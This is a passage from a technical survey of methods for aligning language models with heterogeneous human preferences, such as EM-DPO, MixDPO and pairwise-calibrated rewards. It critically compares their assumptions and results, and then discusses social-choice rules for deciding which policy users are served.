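EM-DPO cannot determine the number of preference types, K, by itself. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several values and chose four for both datasets, although the personality data had three types. Accuracy showed no trend as K changed. The reward margins peaked at four or rose only slightly beyond it, but they came from the best policy for each group, and adding policies gives more chances of a high margin. Their method of choosing K also requires a validation set with many choices from a small but diverse group of people, and having such a group already provides some of the information needed to identify the types.

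Memory and computing time also limit the number of types, K. Memory use grows in proportion to K, and computing time grows at least as fast because more types may need more rounds. A DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and four policies over five rounds could require up to twenty runs. Sharing some parameters between the policies reduces memory use but makes the policies less independent.

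There may also be no correct K. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences probably lie on a continuum, but defend types as an approximation that is common in economics and psychology and easier to interpret. The Community Alignment scores described earlier formed a single broad cluster. On such data, a larger K divides the population more finely, and people near a boundary may have more in common with people just across it than with the rest of their own type.

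Within each type, the M-step is ordinary DPO on weighted records, so the effects of pooling a whole population can recur within a type. In the four-country test, for example, a perfect policy for Mexico at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of supporting the army's use over opposing it by (84/13)¹⁰, or about 127 million. About one in eight Mexican respondents would then almost never get an answer that reflects their view. If a type contains people with several different tastes, its policy can also be a compromise that suits none of them.

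Under the bound by Brodkey and colleagues described earlier, the loss shrinks as people agree more. When the groups are known in advance, the bound also applies to each group separately, so a mixture helps to the extent that people within a group agree. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a single policy.

### What other methods assume and require

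Other methods differ from EM-DPO mainly in what they suppose about people, and this determines the data they need.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | Each annotator belongs to one of K types, with uncertain membership | Choices grouped by annotator, or three-way choices | K policies |
| Hard clustering | The same, but with membership treated as certain | Choices grouped by annotator | K reward models or policies |
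| Mixture-of-experts DPO | A type is drawn afresh for each comparison | Ordinary comparisons | K policies, or one with K output layers |
| Group distributional preference optimization | A stated belief explains each preference | Comparisons labelled with beliefs | One policy |
| MixDPO | Everyone has the same ranking but not the same strength of preference | Ordinary comparisons | One policy |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Every annotator has a fixed ranking | Several votes on each pair | Several reward models |

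### Hard clustering

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) assigns each annotator entirely to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refits each model to its own annotators. The person with an 85% probability of belonging to type 1 would count fully towards type 1. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also learns a mixture of reward models through an EM algorithm. Chidambaram and colleagues class this algorithm as hard clustering and argue that EM-DPO's partial memberships have better theoretical guarantees.

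One reason to prefer partial memberships is that hard clustering can find differences between annotators that don't exist. Suppose no annotator cares about length, and each chooses between a long and a short response three times by flipping a coin. Hard clustering with two types puts the people who chose long two or three times in one group and everybody else in the other. The first group chose long 75% of the time and the second 25%, even though all the annotators have the same preferences. With unlimited annotators, the likelihood that EM maximises is highest when both types choose long half the time. Hard clustering makes this error less often when each person supplies many choices, because fewer people then favour one length heavily by chance.

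### Types drawn afresh for each comparison

In *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025) train several policies, which they call experts, without knowing who made which choice. Their E-step has the same form as EM-DPO's but uses one comparison at a time. In the earlier example, the first choice alone would give type 1 a probability of 73%, and the other two choices would not raise it.

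This makes the method usable on ordinary datasets but leaves it without evidence of which choices came from the same person. When annotators split evenly on a pair of responses, the method therefore cannot distinguish two indifferent experts from two with opposite preferences.

In one experiment, Bohne and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write film reviews, using automatic scores for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar as three conflicting standards. The experts shared one network but had separate output layers. Their average posterior weights started at one third and ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. The assignments therefore stayed close to uniform, although Bohne and colleagues describe the result as a clear separation.

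The mixture scored higher than plain DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216), and lower on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). Keeping the type weights fixed at one third gave similar scores. With three fully separate copies of GPT-2, the grammar score rose to 0.465, and the informativeness score was still slightly below plain DPO's.

In a second version, a small network called a gate sets the weights based on the prompt, and it could also take information about the user as input. Bohne and colleagues tested this version on a mix of film and book reviews. Sentiment scores rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. But both groups wanted positive reviews, and the prompt helped show which kind to write, so the test involved two tasks more than two conflicting preferences.

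*Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization*, a poster by Bohne, Polak and colleagues, reports higher win rates than plain DPO in a test with four types of user, who value helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. GPT-4 supplied all the preferences and GPT-4o judged the results, so the test does not show whether the method finds types among people.

### Preferences explained by a stated belief

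Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, propose group distributional preference optimization, which avoids searching for hidden types by labelling the reason for each preference. The model first produces a belief $b$, such as "very bad job" in reply to a question about the European Union's climate policy, and then a response that expresses it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid b,x)$$

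One part of the loss moves the model's distribution of beliefs towards the proportions in which the population holds them. Another part is ordinary DPO with the belief included in the prompt. The choices of someone who approves of the policy and someone who disapproves no longer contradict each other, because they are paired with different beliefs in the prompt.

Yao and colleagues first examined how plain DPO handles conflicting opinions. They trained two small open models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, on survey-based dialogues. The reward margin grew on records where the chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling on records where the chosen response expressed the least common one.

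They conclude that conflicting preferences skew DPO towards the majority. Negative margins alone are weak evidence of a fault, because any single reward function that favours the majority's response must give a negative margin when the minority's response wins. The opinions the models produced are more informative. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distribution of beliefs in Pythia-2.8B's output and the country's real distribution. The distance is zero when the two are identical.

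| Training | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Group distributional preference optimization | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

DPO more than doubled the distance in every country, as the earlier two-camp calculations would predict for a small β. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2 Large in all three countries.

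The new method's lower distances are less surprising, since part of its loss directly minimises the gap to the target distribution. When Yao and colleagues trained with each part of the loss separately, the belief term narrowed the gap considerably and the DPO term did not. The method also did best on Amazon film reviews, where the star rating served as the belief.

Few preference datasets contain such labels. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring beliefs from the text, but that would be difficult when the preference is between two equally correct explanations of different lengths. The model also samples a new belief for each prompt, so it can reproduce a country's split on every question without preserving which opinions the same person holds.

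### Varying strength with a shared ranking

MixDPO, from Imai and colleagues, assumes that annotators differ in how strongly they prefer a response, not in which response they prefer. It replaces the fixed β in the DPO loss with a random choice sharpness κ. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log ratios, training minimises

$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\kappa}\big[\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta)\big]$$

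MixDPO trains the policy and the distribution of κ together. Imai and colleagues tried two standard distributions for κ, lognormal and gamma. Both allow only positive values, so every simulated annotator ranks the responses in the same order, though some follow that order more reliably than others. For the two camps that want formal and casual replies, MixDPO would have to model the minority's choices as errors by people with weak preferences.

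Training with MixDPO can even reduce the minority's influence. Suppose κ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, averaging 0.1, and the policy strongly favours the response that an annotator rejected, with $\Delta$ at −30. Under plain DPO with β = 0.1, the gradient of this record's loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size 0.095. Under MixDPO it is 0.015, because a low κ can account for the annotator's choice. Giving such records less weight helps if they are mistakes but does harm if they come from a consistent minority.

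Imai and colleagues compared each trained model's responses with those of the supervised fine-tuned model, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
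| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Helpful and Harmless, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Helpful and Harmless, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The gamma version gained 11 points in the first row but lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's dataset. The lognormal version did at least as well as DPO throughout. We can't tell from a single judge's verdicts whether people with different preferences are each better off. DPO was also tested only at β = 0.1, so another fixed value might have produced some of the same gains.

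Imai and colleagues also found larger reward margins across demographic groups in PRISM, including small ones. These margins share a weakness with EM-DPO's: they can grow just because the model becomes more confident.

The MixDPO paper proposes the learned spread of κ as a measure of how varied a dataset's preferences are. The spread was generally highest for Community Alignment and lowest for Anthropic's dataset, which the paper treats as fairly uniform. But Anthropic's dataset combines judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so the spread of κ may be narrow even when annotators follow different standards. MixDPO's practical advantage is that it trains one policy and takes only 2% to 10% longer than DPO.

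### Matching the votes without claiming to find the types

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the true types, and instead look for a small set of reward functions whose weighted votes match the annotators' votes. If 70% of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, reward functions with a total weight of about 0.7 should rank response 1 higher. They call such a set pairwise calibrated and measure its error by the average squared difference between the share of annotators who prefer a response and the total weight of the reward functions that rank it higher.

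A modest number of reward functions is enough for good calibration. If $k$ annotators were drawn at random and their true reward functions had equal weights, the expected squared error on a pair where a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer one response would be $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some set of 25 reward functions must therefore have an average squared error of at most 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set. They also prove that removing reward functions with extreme views need not harm calibration much.

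In practice, the algorithm adds one reward model at a time. It trains each new model to predict the part of the vote that the existing set gets wrong, then refits all the weights. The tests used sets of up to eight models on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a Reddit summary dataset with human votes, and PersonalLLM, where the votes come from reward models. On unseen prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve.

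In that comparison, the single reward function can only assign the whole vote to one response, so its squared error on a pair with a 70/30 split is at least 0.09. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model predicts probabilities and could match this split exactly. The result therefore shows that several deterministic reward functions represent a divided vote better than one does, but not that they predict votes better than a standard reward model.

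Matching the votes on every pair also doesn't show which preferences belong together. Suppose half of the annotators like long, formal replies and the other half like short, casual ones, and each comparison varies only length or only formality. The votes on every pair split evenly. A reward function for long, casual replies and another for short, formal ones would match these votes perfectly, although no annotator has either combination of preferences. Halpern and colleagues do not claim that matching the votes identifies real groups, and they consider stable groups a poor description of preferences that change with context. They assume that each annotator has a fixed ranking in a given context. If every annotator is inconsistent about a pair, the method will represent the noise as two opposing viewpoints.

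### Human data with annotator identities

The tests of EM-DPO used simulated annotators who fitted its assumptions. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) applied hard clustering to real comparisons of Reddit summaries, each tagged with a worker ID. They represented each of 21 workers with 16 learned numbers, split the workers into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. The pooled model ranked 52.1% of test pairs correctly, and the two group models ranked 53.2% and 52.7%.

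All three are close to guessing, so they are weak evidence for types. The lists of numbers add little support. The most similar pair of workers the paper mentions had a cosine similarity of 0.45, and if the lists were random, about seven of the 210 pairs would exceed that. Shashidhar and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Splitting the workers at random would be a useful control.

A larger study from November 2026 found no benefit from modelling individuals. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, do not sort people into types. They give each person $u$ a reward function with a shared part and a personal part:

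$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes from the text, and $V$ contains a few reward directions common to everyone. The whole population shares the weights $\bar w$, and $\delta_u$ is person $u$'s deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows how much the personal part contributes. This design also lets people differ by any amount, so it doesn't force a continuum into K types.

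On 200 Community Alignment annotators, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the model ranked about 67% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the existing reward model. The whole improvement came from the shared part, since removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was similar for annotators with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, too, a person's own reward function predicted their choices about as well as another randomly chosen person's.

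Eldagla and colleagues then checked whether their method could find personal differences at all. On simulated annotators with conflicting tastes, each annotator's own reward function predicted its choices 40 points more accurately than other annotators' reward functions did. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences with this amount of data, but it could still miss weaker ones.

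They also tested whether a few comparisons are enough to adapt a model to a new user. After 5 comparisons, the adapted model was 1.2 points less accurate than the shared one, and it was no better after 10, 25 or 50.

These results conflict with more favourable ones for LoRe, an earlier method that gives each person a weighted mix of shared reward functions. When Eldagla and colleagues replicated LoRe, it reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but only 61% on new pairs, which was worse than the reward model it started from. According to correspondence with LoRe's developers, a bug in the released code had affected the higher accuracies they first published.

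PRISM has only about 19 comparisons per person, which could explain its result. Suppose one type of person prefers longer responses 60% of the time and another type 40%. Even if all 19 comparisons tested length, sorting people by whether they chose the longer or shorter response more often would put 19% of them in the wrong type. With 225 comparisons, it would misplace about 0.1%.

PRISM's design makes the comparisons even less informative. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that after the opening message, every turn offered two responses from the model the participant had rated highest. Two responses from the same model often differ little in the ways that would reveal a person's values. *PRISM-X* adds that few datasets have the features needed for personalised preference learning.

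Sparse data are a less convincing explanation for Community Alignment, where people made far more comparisons. Much of the disagreement there may come from inconsistency, or from tastes that change with the prompt, rather than from stable differences between people. But Eldagla and colleagues used only English comparisons, which leaves out much of the dataset's cultural range. They also represented each text with numbers from a model trained to give every response a single score, which may have discarded the features on which people differ.

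## Choosing what to serve: one shared policy or one for each type

After a developer has found the annotator types and trained a policy for each, someone still has to decide what a user receives. Knowing the types is not enough to decide this, because several reasonable rules for combining them give different answers.

### Five rules and one example

Let $w_u$ be the share of users who belong to type $u$, and let $\pi_u$ be that type's own policy. The regret of type $u$ under a policy π is the reward it loses compared with its own policy:

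$$R_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[r_u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u]$$

A developer could then do any of the following:

- maximise the average reward, $\max_\pi \sum_u w_u\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u]$
- maximise the reward of the worst-off type, $\max_\pi \min_u \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u]$, known as max-min
- minimise the largest regret, $\min_\pi \max_u R_u(\pi)$
- draw a type at random for each answer, $\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$
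- give each user their own type's policy, $\pi(y\mid x,u)=\pi_u(y\mid x)$

The rules that optimise an objective normally include the KL penalty too, but they are easier to compare without it. In the earlier summary example, type A valued short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, type B at 4, 1 and 0, and type C at 0, 1 and 0. Suppose A now makes up 40% of users, and B and C 30% each. The table shows the reward each type gets.

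| Rule | What users receive | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Always long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Max-min | Always medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Largest regret | Half short, half long | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Random type | 40% long, 30% short, 30% medium | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Own policy | Each type's favourite | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.1 |

Max-min and the regret rule do not depend on how many users belong to each type. Type C would determine the max-min policy even if only one user in a thousand belonged to it. The regret rule gives C nothing because C can lose at most 1, while A and B can each lose 4.

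With the KL penalty, the average-reward policy is proportional to $\prod_u \pi_u^{w_u}$, a geometric mean of the types' own policies. Drawing a type at random and using its policy gives their arithmetic mean instead. If one type's policy almost never produces a response, the average-reward policy may almost never produce it either, but the random draw still will if another type likes it.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* adds two options: showing the user several answers side by side, and condensing them into a consensus statement. It also notes that random draws preserve variety over repeated use, which is valuable in creative work.

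### Does comparison data rule out max-min?

As mentioned earlier, Shirali and colleagues proved that only weighted sums of the types' rewards give a ranking unaffected by each type's unknown constant, which would exclude max-min. For example, suppose we add 10 to all of type C's rewards, so that it values the summaries at 10, 11 and 10. Its reward gaps are the same, so it makes the same choices, and no amount of comparison data can be used to tell which version of type C is correct. The average reward of every summary rises by 3, and long still comes first. But type C is no longer the worst off under any policy, so max-min switches from always serving medium to serving short half the time and long half the time.

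The general argument concerns a function $f$ that combines the types' rewards for one response into a single score. Under a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the differences between scores. It is therefore unaffected by a list of constants $c$, one for each type, only if

$$f(r_2+c)-f(r_1+c)=f(r_2)-f(r_1)$$

for any two lists of rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. Setting $r_1$ to zero and writing $g(r)=f(r)-f(0)$ turns this into $g(r+c)=g(r)+g(c)$. The only continuous functions with that property are weighted sums, so $f$ must be a weighted sum plus a constant, which mathematicians call an affine function. Shirali and colleagues state the result for rankings of responses, where it needs a small qualification, since the cube of the average ranks responses in the same order as the average.

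The same objection applies to Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. In an example from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of the annotators and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare favours the first response by 4 to 3. If we add 100 to the second half's utilities for both responses, it favours the other response by 303 to 204. The survey suggests that two comparisons per annotator can identify the distribution of types, and so would let a developer optimise any such measure. That is true only if something fixes each type's zero point. In the survey's linear models, the zero point is the reward of a response whose features are all coded as zero, and the researcher chooses the coding.

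Defenders of max-min can reject either of two assumptions in the argument. The first is that developers have only comparisons, but ratings on a scale where zero means "useless to me" could fix the constants. The second is that $f$ scores each response independently of the others. Regret avoids this assumption by comparing a policy with the type's own best one, so the constants cancel. They also cancel if a developer maximises the smallest improvement over the reference policy.

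Using the average reward also requires assuming that all types share the same choice sharpness κ. If type A's choices are twice as sharp as the developer thinks, its true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 2. The choice data are the same, but short now has the highest average reward instead of long. If the developer has only the choice data, unknown units undermine the average as much as unknown constants undermine max-min.

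### How max-min's defenders can respond

Chakraborty and colleagues base MaxMin-RLHF on the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which gives priority to the worst-off group. Their objective takes the minimum after averaging over responses, so the theorem about $f$ does not strictly cover it, but the summary example shows that the constants still change the result.

*MPO* (2025) describes max-min as a generalisation of a weighted sum of rewards, with the weights set as unfavourably as possible. In the summary example, the max-min policy is the best policy for a population entirely of type C. If 10 is added to C's rewards, the max-min policy becomes one of the best policies for a population split evenly between A and B. Max-min therefore does correspond to a weighted sum, but the weights depend on constants that nobody can measure.

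A better defence comes from Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem about training with a single reward model. The theorem gives a lower bound on a group's loss, and this bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls. The loss is the gap between what the group gets and what its own policy would have given it, including the KL penalty. This is a form of regret, so the theorem supports minimising the largest regret at least as well as it supports maximising the smallest reward.

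Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the records from group $g$. The loss depends only on reward gaps, so the constants have no effect. The training algorithm gives more weight to groups with higher accumulated losses. On global opinion data, this improved results for the worst-performing groups and made losses more equal across groups than standard training did. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance.

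However, a high loss does not always mean that a policy serves a group badly. Suppose one group is indifferent between two responses and another prefers response 1 by a margin of 2. The indifferent group's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the policy's reward gap is zero, and the other group's is lowest, at 0.37, when the gap is 2. If both groups share one policy, the worst-group loss is lowest at a gap of zero, because any other gap raises the indifferent group's loss. Minimizing the worst-group loss therefore produces a policy that fits the indifferent group's random choices and does not reflect the only real preference.

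Ramesh and colleagues avoid this conflict by putting the group's label in the prompt, which lets the policy treat the groups differently. Their method is therefore closer to one policy per type, and it needs each user's label at deployment. They prove that the worst-case rule does not change the optimum of an unrestricted policy that is given the label, so the rule mainly affects how much training effort goes to each group when the network is limited. Brodkey and colleagues object that the rule controls only the largest loss, so a group with a smaller loss may still be far from its own best result.

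### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues calculate regret without a reward model by using the implicit rewards of the type policies that EM-DPO produces:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\!\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]$$

They count a negative regret as zero, so serving one type better than its own policy does cannot make up for serving another badly.

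Optimising this directly would require generating text continuously while keeping every type policy in memory. Their lighter algorithm starts with equal weights on the types and runs DPO for a few batches. It then measures each type's regret, raises the weights of the types with the most regret, and repeats. Each record's weight is an average of the type weights, weighted by the probability that its annotator belongs to each type. If an annotator is type 1 with probability 85% and type 2 with probability 15%, the record's weight starts at 0.5. If the type weights shift to 0.2 and 0.8, the record's weight falls to 0.29.

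The table gives the regrets on the opinion and personality data from the previous section, for the four groups that EM-DPO found in each. The equal mix averages the four type policies.

| Data | Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Min-max regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Opinions | Plain DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Opinions | Equal mix | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 |
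| Personalities | Min-max regret | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Personalities | Plain DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 |
| Personalities | Equal mix | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 |

The algorithm cut the largest regret under plain DPO by 46% on the opinion data, where the worst-served group was Mexico, and by 17% on the personality data. Chidambaram and colleagues' statement that it almost halved the regrets on the personality data is true only in comparison with the equal mix. Group 4 in that dataset did slightly worse under the algorithm than under plain DPO.

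The equal mix had the largest regret on both datasets. A type's expected reward under this mix is the average of its rewards under the component policies, so each type mostly gets answers meant for other types.

These regrets seem to be in units of implicit reward, because one of them is 6.26 and the largest possible loss under the invented personalities' true rewards is 6. The regrets therefore measure distance from the learned type policies, which predicted the two opposed personalities' choices only 58% of the time. An overconfident type policy would also inflate the regrets.

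The lighter algorithm can also miss the best policy, because each round still runs DPO on pooled labels. In the earlier example of horror, romance and science fiction fans, the three types start with equal weights and have equal regrets, so the weights never change. At β = 0.1, the policy keeps producing bland stories, with a regret of 9.8 for each type. Picking a genre at random would reduce this to 8. Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a version that searches over combinations of the type policies, and prove that it solves this restricted problem efficiently.

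### Relabelling with the average reward

A developer who chooses the average reward can still use ordinary DPO after relabelling the comparisons with the average of the types' reward models. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer response 2, which they value at 1, over response 1, which they value at 0.5. The other 10% find response 2 offensive and value it at −10, but also value response 1 at 0.5. The pool chooses response 2 in 56% of comparisons, so with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, a DPO-trained policy would produce it 92% of the time. But the average reward is 0.6 higher for response 1. If the new labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, response 1 wins 65% of comparisons, and the policy produces response 2 only 0.2% of the time.

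The labels have to keep this uncertainty. If the developer always marked the response with the higher average as the winner, the best-fitting gap would be infinite and the size of the average preference would be lost. Relabelling also works with unequal weights, so a developer could give disadvantaged users more influence by changing only the averaging step.

### The case for personalisation

Every type in the summary example does at least as well with its own policy as with any shared one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes this the main argument for personalisation, since minorities gain without the majority losing anything. The argument is most convincing when people differ in several ways at once. If a shared policy follows a 70% majority on each of formality, detail and tone, and these preferences are independent,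 only 34% of users get what they want on all three.

Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. But the Community Alignment study in the previous section found that modelling individuals did not help predict their choices. The benefit probably depends on the task and on how much data the system has on each user.

Shirali and colleagues point out that a shared policy is the natural choice when the system cannot tell which type a user belongs to. In the earlier example, where 70% of users want formal replies and 30% want casual ones, always replying formally satisfies 70%. Guessing each user's type satisfies more people only if more than 70% of the guesses are right. With 65% accuracy, fewer people would be satisfied overall, but the minority would get its preferred reply 65% of the time instead of never.

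Shirali and colleagues also mention cases where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Gârbacea agrees, and proposes to personalise within limits:

- Style, length, format and technical level can follow the user.
- Value-laden or sensitive topics need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them.
- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others should be the same for everyone.

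This proposal is easy to apply to length and format, which accounted for much of the disagreement in the human data. But some of the disagreement was about whether a request was safe and how to refuse it. Treating safety as universal leaves open whose view of safety should apply. Gârbacea would settle the limits through transparent deliberation that people can contest.

Personalisation might also reinforce what users already believe. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that it could narrow the information people see. Gârbacea adds that satisfying current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads people to reconsider them. Both are arguments rather than experimental findings about personalised language models. Shared models may also reduce diversity. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed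 neutral on a contested question.

### Guarantees for groups

Brodkey and colleagues propose a compromise for systems that know something about their users, such as their age or occupation, but not their individual preferences. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. The algorithm keeps one distribution over responses for each group and serves each user a weighted blend of the distributions for that user's groups. This avoids the need for a separate policy for every combination of groups, which would soon be impractical because ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations. The algorithm needs only one comparison per person.

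With enough data, every listed group is guaranteed the same unavoidable distortion factor that Nash learning achieves for the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. At κ = 4.6, each group gets at least 43% of the average utility that policy would give it. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group makes up 1% of users, the total is ten times what it would be at 10%.

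In the coffee experiment described earlier, Nash learning raised the population's average utility but lowered utility for several groups. Serving everyone a random coffee left the worst-served group closer to its best policy than Nash learning did.

In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" under 16 personas. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group's best policy was worth 1.36 times what the group received, compared with 1.07 times under the group-based method. Choosing an answer at random did much worse here, at 1.74 times, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Both experiments used a short, fixed list of options, so they do not show how well the group-based method would work for a language model that writes its own responses.

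### What experiments can decide

Experiments could resolve several of these disputes by measuring how often a system assigns users to the right type, what each type receives under each rule, and whether people who use a personalised model for months see fewer opposing views. They could also rule out policies that are worse for everybody, such as the one that writes bland stories.

But when one type gains and another loses, even someone who knew every reward exactly would have to decide whether the gain justifies the loss. In the example, always writing long summaries gives the highest average reward of any shared policy, but A gains while types B and C get nothing. Always writing medium summaries gives every type a little.

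Some of these value judgements look like technical settings. Only the groups on Brodkey and colleagues' list get a guarantee. Choosing the number of types, K, is also a value judgement under max-min, because dividing the population more finely can give a very small type control of the policy. The choice of annotators determines whose preferences enter the calculation.

Shirali and colleagues recommend the average reward, but they caution against treating the trained policy as a statement of what the population wants, even when the estimate is accurate. They view the policy as a decision-making tool that may not reflect people's underlying interests or values.
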